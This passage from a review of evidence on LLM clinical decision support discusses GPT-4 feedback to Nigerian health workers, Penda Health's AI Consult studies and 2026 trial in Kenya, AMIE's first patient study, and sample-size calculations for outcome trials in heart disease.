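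High blood pressure seems to account for much of the disagreement. The LLM often prompted workers to treat it, although its instructions listed this as a low priority in these clinics. The academic reviewers gave more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The reviewers may have understood the long-term risks better, and the on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the pills.

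The possibility that reviewers were misled by the text does not fully explain the disagreement. They had the on-site physician's own note and the test results, so they knew some of what the worker had missed. The researchers also had GPT-5 judge the harm from the plans, and it found no significant improvement either, although it too could work only from text. The on-site physicians had to grade each plan against their own diagnosis, so a worker who was right where the physician was wrong would have lost marks.

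### Laboratory tests

The laboratory results don't depend on either group's opinion. The team offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients in certain age and sex groups who had relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered the tests. The table shows how many patients had a test included in each plan. Patients without the condition include some who had no relevant symptoms and so didn't need a test.

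| Patients the plan would have tested | Draft | Revised | On-site physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| With malaria (15 in total) | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Without malaria | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| With a urinary tract infection (15) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Without a urinary tract infection | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| With anemia (49) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Without anemia | 37 | 60 | 16 |

The LLM's feedback removed 22 unnecessary malaria tests but added 36 unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. Overall, the revised plans would have caught 20 of 79 cases, compared with 19 for the drafts. They missed one malaria case that the drafts would have caught, which was partly the worker's mistake. The LLM's feedback was to confirm a positive test before treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

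Extra tests cost about 50 cents each, so they could still be worthwhile if they detect an occasional case. But treatment did not match the patients' test results significantly better. The physicians caught almost as many cases with far fewer tests, but they too would have missed 45 of the 49 patients with anemia, so agreement with the physician is an imperfect measure of good care.

### Which recommendations the workers followed

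The LLM recommended an average of 3.8 changes to each patient's note. GPT-5 compared these recommendations with the on-site physician's plan and classified 53% as changes that would bring the worker's note closer to the plan, 35% as changes that would move it further away, and the rest as having no clear direction. Workers followed 34% of all recommendations. Abaluck and colleagues' counts give the following acceptance rates.

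| Type of recommendation | Followed if it moved closer to the physician | Followed if it moved further away |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |

Overall, the workers did little better than if they had picked recommendations at random. They were more selective about prescriptions and advice, but this isn't visible in the overall figures because many of the helpful recommendations concerned the history and examination, and workers seldom followed those. They missed an opportunity, since asking the patient another question might have supplied a fact that the note lacked.

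### The same model with the physician's observations

Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the workers' incomplete notes contributed to the disagreement. They reran the LLM with the physician's record of symptoms and findings in place of the worker's, but kept the worker's diagnosis and plan. If missing facts were the main problem, the LLM's recommendations should have moved much closer to what the physician did.

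For prescriptions and tests together, the number of LLM recommendations per patient that would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's rose slightly, from 0.86 to 0.98, and the number that would have moved it further away fell slightly, from 0.92 to 0.83. Most of the improvement was in tests. Across all types of recommendation, the LLM still made about 1.2 per patient that would have moved the worker's plan further from the physician's.

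The drafts differed from the physicians' plans by about 3.3 items per patient (2.7 prescriptions and 0.6 tests for the three conditions). The better record improved the balance of recommendations by about 0.2 (0.13 + 0.09). By this rough calculation, it would have closed only about 6% of the gap, even if workers had followed every recommendation and each recommendation had settled one difference.

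Incomplete notes therefore explain some of the poor advice on testing but not much else. Model errors may not account for all of the rest, because the physician's record may also have been incomplete and some departures from the physician's plan may have been improvements. The prompt also still included the worker's diagnosis, and the dental radiology study found that a wrong diagnosis in the prompt can lead an LLM to make the same mistake. A newer model than GPT-4 might be less prone to this and might make better use of the physician's observations.

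### How far this applies to subspecialty trials

The text in the AMIE trial was much more informative than a health worker's note, because specialists had measured the echocardiograms and classified the gene variants. When a decision depends mostly on such results, a grader who reads the reports has much of the same evidence as the doctor who saw the patient. The advice also went to cardiologists rather than health workers. The Nigerian results are therefore a poor guide to how much AMIE would help a cardiologist.

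In the AMIE trial, the clearest gain was that fewer answers lacked important content, and graders can easily recognize a more complete plan. They are less likely to know that the patient has already refused a defibrillator, can't exercise because of a bad hip, or has no contact with the relatives who need screening.

Graders can judge some of these practical matters from text if the form asks about them. In the study of AMIE at a primary care clinic, the doctors had met the patients, while AMIE had only chatted with them. Graders found no significant difference between AMIE's plans and the doctors' in appropriateness or safety, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

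Grades are probably least likely to mislead for a diagnosis that rests on a measured wall thickness or a well-understood gene variant. They are more likely to mislead for management decisions, which depend on the patient's wishes, other illnesses and earlier treatment. AMIE also seemed to help cardiologists most with management.

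## What happened to patients in clinics

Few studies have followed patients after a clinician used an LLM. The largest took place at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, run most consultations there and treat conditions ranging from colds to high blood pressure. This work is very different from treating inherited heart disease, but these studies can test whether improving clinicians' written plans improves patients' health.

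### How AI Consult works

Penda built its LLM tool, AI Consult, into its electronic medical record. When an officer finishes a field, such as the symptoms or the prescription, the software sends the note so far to GPT-4o. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines and sample responses. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action in less than three seconds on average. Green means no concerns. Yellow means there is advice that the officer can choose to open. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave the plan unchanged.

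Officers had to press a button to use an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. A tool that reads every note can also help officers who don't suspect a gap, whereas a doctor chatting with a model has to think of the question first.

### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics access to it. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits.

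From March onward, the officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% CI 6.9 to 24.2) and 13% fewer treatment errors (6.8 to 18.3). That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

The gains in diagnosis and treatment seem to have depended on coaching. During the first month, diagnostic errors fell by only 6.4% and treatment errors by 4.3%, and both differences could have been due to chance. Penda then showed officers how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues, and had peers coach them. By the end, about 20% of visits with AI Consult finished with an unresolved red alert, compared with about 40% in the other group, where the software recorded alerts without displaying them.

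Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and the physicians who rated their work saw only those notes. Ratings by two OpenAI models showed a reduction in treatment errors of about 20%, larger than the physicians found. One possible reason is that officers had learned to write notes that LLMs rate highly. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

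Patients treated with AI Consult were not clearly more likely to report feeling better. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them and 4.3% of other patients said they were not feeling better (P = 0.23), but only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behavior can be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the drugs.

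### The 2026 randomized trial

Agweyu and colleagues then tested AI Consult in a cluster-randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use it and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Neither the patients nor the research assistants who phoned them on days 3 and 14 knew which group the patients were in.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This covered a return to primary care with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems ranging from an inappropriate prescription to death. Two family physicians from a panel of six reviewed each possible failure without knowing which group the patient's officer was in.

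The table gives the main result and some of the secondary ones. The odds ratios allow for differences between clinics and between officers.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
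| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with a fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The reviewers attributed no hospital admission or death to the tool, but with so few of these events, the trial could have missed a rare harm.

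The expert panel rated 2,000 notes and tended to rate care higher when clinicians had AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% CI 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). These ratings are hard to reconcile with the lack of improvement in antibiotic use or the diagnosis of high blood pressure. The fever group was small, so the trial could have missed a real change there, but the ratings may also partly reflect better-written notes.

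AI Consult cost about 4 US cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool (95% CI 4 to 25), though the researchers chose this analysis after the trial and did not count the full cost of running the system.

### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

More patients had a treatment failure with AI Consult than without it, and the unadjusted odds ratio would be about 1.08, but the adjusted odds ratio favors the tool. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but a likely cause is that the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw officers with AI Consult and 401 saw officers without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

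An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate at both clinics, but it looks harmful in the combined total because most of the patients with AI came from the clinic with sicker patients. Comparing patients within each clinic avoids this mistake. Differences between officers can also distort the raw rate. If a few officers with AI Consult had unusually many failures, all of those failures would raise the raw rate for the AI group, but the adjusted analysis would attribute some of them to those officers.

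The adjusted ratio is therefore the better estimate, and it was the trial's main analysis. However, it is based on only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic and 2 per officer, so it depends heavily on the statistical model. Estimates favored AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this adds little support because the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so most would tend to show an effect in the same direction.

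Public accounts of the trial report different numbers. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, 2.2% and 2.0%. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is the adjusted odds ratio expressed as a percentage. Someone who reads only one account could misjudge how certain the direction of the effect is.

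### How often officers followed the red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232.

The panel thought the officer's decision about the advice was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers ignored only 232 alerts, so they had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of the 716. Since most of the advice was good, the panel probably wanted them to follow more of it. The review covered only the alerts that appeared, so it can't be used to estimate how often AI Consult failed to flag a problem.

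Weak adherence may have reduced the benefit to patients. The researchers tested the tool under ordinary conditions, with no added incentives to use it. In the earlier study, by contrast, diagnostic and treatment errors clearly fell only after Penda began coaching its officers.

The control group may also have performed better than usual. The trial enrolled its first patients on April 22, 2025, four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network of clinics. Unless the researchers kept the same groups, some control officers had just spent 11 weeks with AI Consult. Officers in the earlier study seemed to learn from it, as the share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If control officers retained what they had learned, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

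### No benefit, a small benefit or a late one

Pkhakadze (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care*, calls the result a reality check on using AI without rigorous evidence on outcomes. The trial did not demonstrate a benefit, but the title is too strong if it means that AI Consult has none, because the confidence interval includes odds of failure up to 45% lower.

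The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which is a very large effect for advice that officers often follow only in part. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a fall from 2.0% to about 1.6%. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%,

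n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) / 0.004² ≈ 17,300.

If AI Consult prevented one treatment failure in five, a trial would need about 34,600 patients across two groups to detect the effect reliably, assuming all outcomes are independent. The researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5, which raises the total to about 52,000. The trial analyzed 9,347 patients, which gave it only about a 22% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so a nonsignificant result was likely even if the effect was real.

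The true effect may be smaller still. The figures from the 2025 study imply that reviewing physicians found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without AI Consult, but only 2% of the trial's control patients had a treatment failure. Most errors that a reviewer finds in a note evidently don't lead to a failure within two weeks. If every failure came from a treatment error, and the errors AI Consult prevented were as dangerous as the rest, a 13% fall in errors would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.75%. A trial would need about 138,000 patients to detect that difference.

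That total happens to be close to the 139,000 that Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, told Michigan Public would be needed to detect a meaningful difference. The benefit could be larger if the tool mainly prevents the most dangerous errors, as the red alerts are meant to do.

Alastair Denniston, another co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's account that many primary care patients have illnesses that get better without much treatment. A wrong plan may do these patients no visible harm, and a better one can't improve their recovery much.

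Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. After a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, she listened to his heart and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If Njeri had sent him home, he might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and the trial would have recorded no failure.

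This explanation is plausible for rare findings like that one, but the trial doesn't support it for common chronic disease. If AI Consult helped officers find high blood pressure that would cause strokes years later, new diagnoses should have increased. New diagnoses were slightly less common with the tool, and newly diagnosed patients were less likely to start treatment (17.4% compared with 23.5%), although both differences could be due to chance.

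A very large short-term benefit is unlikely, since even the most favorable end of the trial's confidence interval is short of a halving in the odds of failure. A small benefit seems somewhat more likely than none, given the adjusted ratio and the earlier reduction in errors, but the evidence for it is weak. Abaluck and colleagues likewise found no significant increase in detection of the conditions they tested for when GPT-4 gave feedback on health workers' plans in Nigeria.

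### AMIE's first study with patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* describes a small study that tested AMIE with real patients instead of written cases, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in 2025. Before an urgent care appointment, 100 patients described their problem to AMIE in a text chat. AMIE then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

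A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE's advice could cause harm, or if the patient asked. No chat had to be stopped. On three occasions the physician added something, for example to explain when the patient should seek emergency care.

None of the 100 chats was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, since a 3% rate would produce no stops in 100 chats about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, so a 3% rate would mean more than 40 stopped chats if every patient had used AMIE. The patients were also a selected group, because the study excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care, and required participants to have a computer.

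AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor. Its first choice matched the final diagnosis for 55. Three physicians determined the final diagnosis from the patient's record eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's answer. However, the doctors who wrote those records could read AMIE's list before the appointment, and no test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the patients. If the list influenced what a doctor wrote, it could have made the final diagnosis more likely to match AMIE's.

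Doctors who had read the summary called it helpful in 75% of their survey responses, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The study had no control group of similar patients whose doctors had no summary, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care.

In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge that the study supports no quantitative claims about AMIE's efficacy. It did provide useful information for planning a larger trial. Of 114 patients who began the process, 100 completed a chat. Five others could not because the system failed, and slow responses forced the team to switch to a faster version of Gemini halfway through. In 16 of 60 surveys, doctors reported that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material before the visit. In a randomized trial,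 such problems would reduce any measured benefit.

### Patient outcomes in subspecialty care

No completed randomized trial appears to have measured whether an LLM's subspecialty advice improves patients' health. General cardiologists made fewer clinically significant errors when they used AMIE, but the trial's registration, as CenterWatch reproduces it, describes grading by experts and includes no patient outcomes.

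A registered trial in heart failure comes closer. Power's *Clinical Decision Support Tool for Heart Failure* describes a tool for cardiology clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts. According to PaidTrials' *Large Language Model-Generated Messages to Improve Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy in Heart Failure*, apparently a listing of the same trial, an LLM reads the patient's record and writes the clinician a short message that suggests drug changes and warns of problems such as low blood pressure or poor kidney function. The trial is cluster-randomized by clinician.

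The trial's main outcome is whether clinicians improve the patient's drug treatment within 30 days. This is a better measure than an expert's grade because it depends on what clinicians do for real patients. Hospital admission for heart failure is only part of a secondary safety outcome, which also includes side effects such as kidney injury. Thirty days may be long enough to detect some harms of a drug change but is probably too short to show most of its benefits.

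Heart failure is a practical condition for studying effects on health because serious events are common. *Design and architecture of a generative AI supported nonphysician delivered model* (Navarese, 2026) cites a 23% risk of death or readmission within six months of leaving the hospital. The paper describes the design of SIST-HF SIRIO, a trial in which nonphysician health workers manage heart failure drugs with support from generative AI.

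The table applies the same formula and design effect (1.5) to a one-fifth reduction in each of three outcomes. The 1% death rate for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is within the range of 0.5 to 2% a year given earlier.

| Outcome | Without help | With help | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure in Kenyan primary care, 14 days | 2.0% | 1.6% | 52,000 |
| Death or readmission after hospital care for heart failure, 6 months | 23% | 18.4% | 3,600 |
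| Cardiovascular death in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, 1 year | 1.0% | 0.8% | 105,000 |

A few large hospitals could recruit 3,600 patients with heart failure, but no ordinary trial could come close to recruiting 105,000 patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Longer follow-up would help because more patients would have an event, but the model would be many generations out of date by the time the trial ended.

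Researchers who study inherited heart disease will therefore probably have to measure an outcome that occurs sooner than death. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to the LLM and outcomes, such as death, that matter more but have many other causes. For heart failure, changes in drug treatment are a reasonable compromise because earlier trials have shown that the right drugs improve prognosis. For inherited cardiomyopathies, a trial could count how many relatives were examined and how many of them had the disease, whereas the AMIE trial could show only that a cardiologist had recommended screening.
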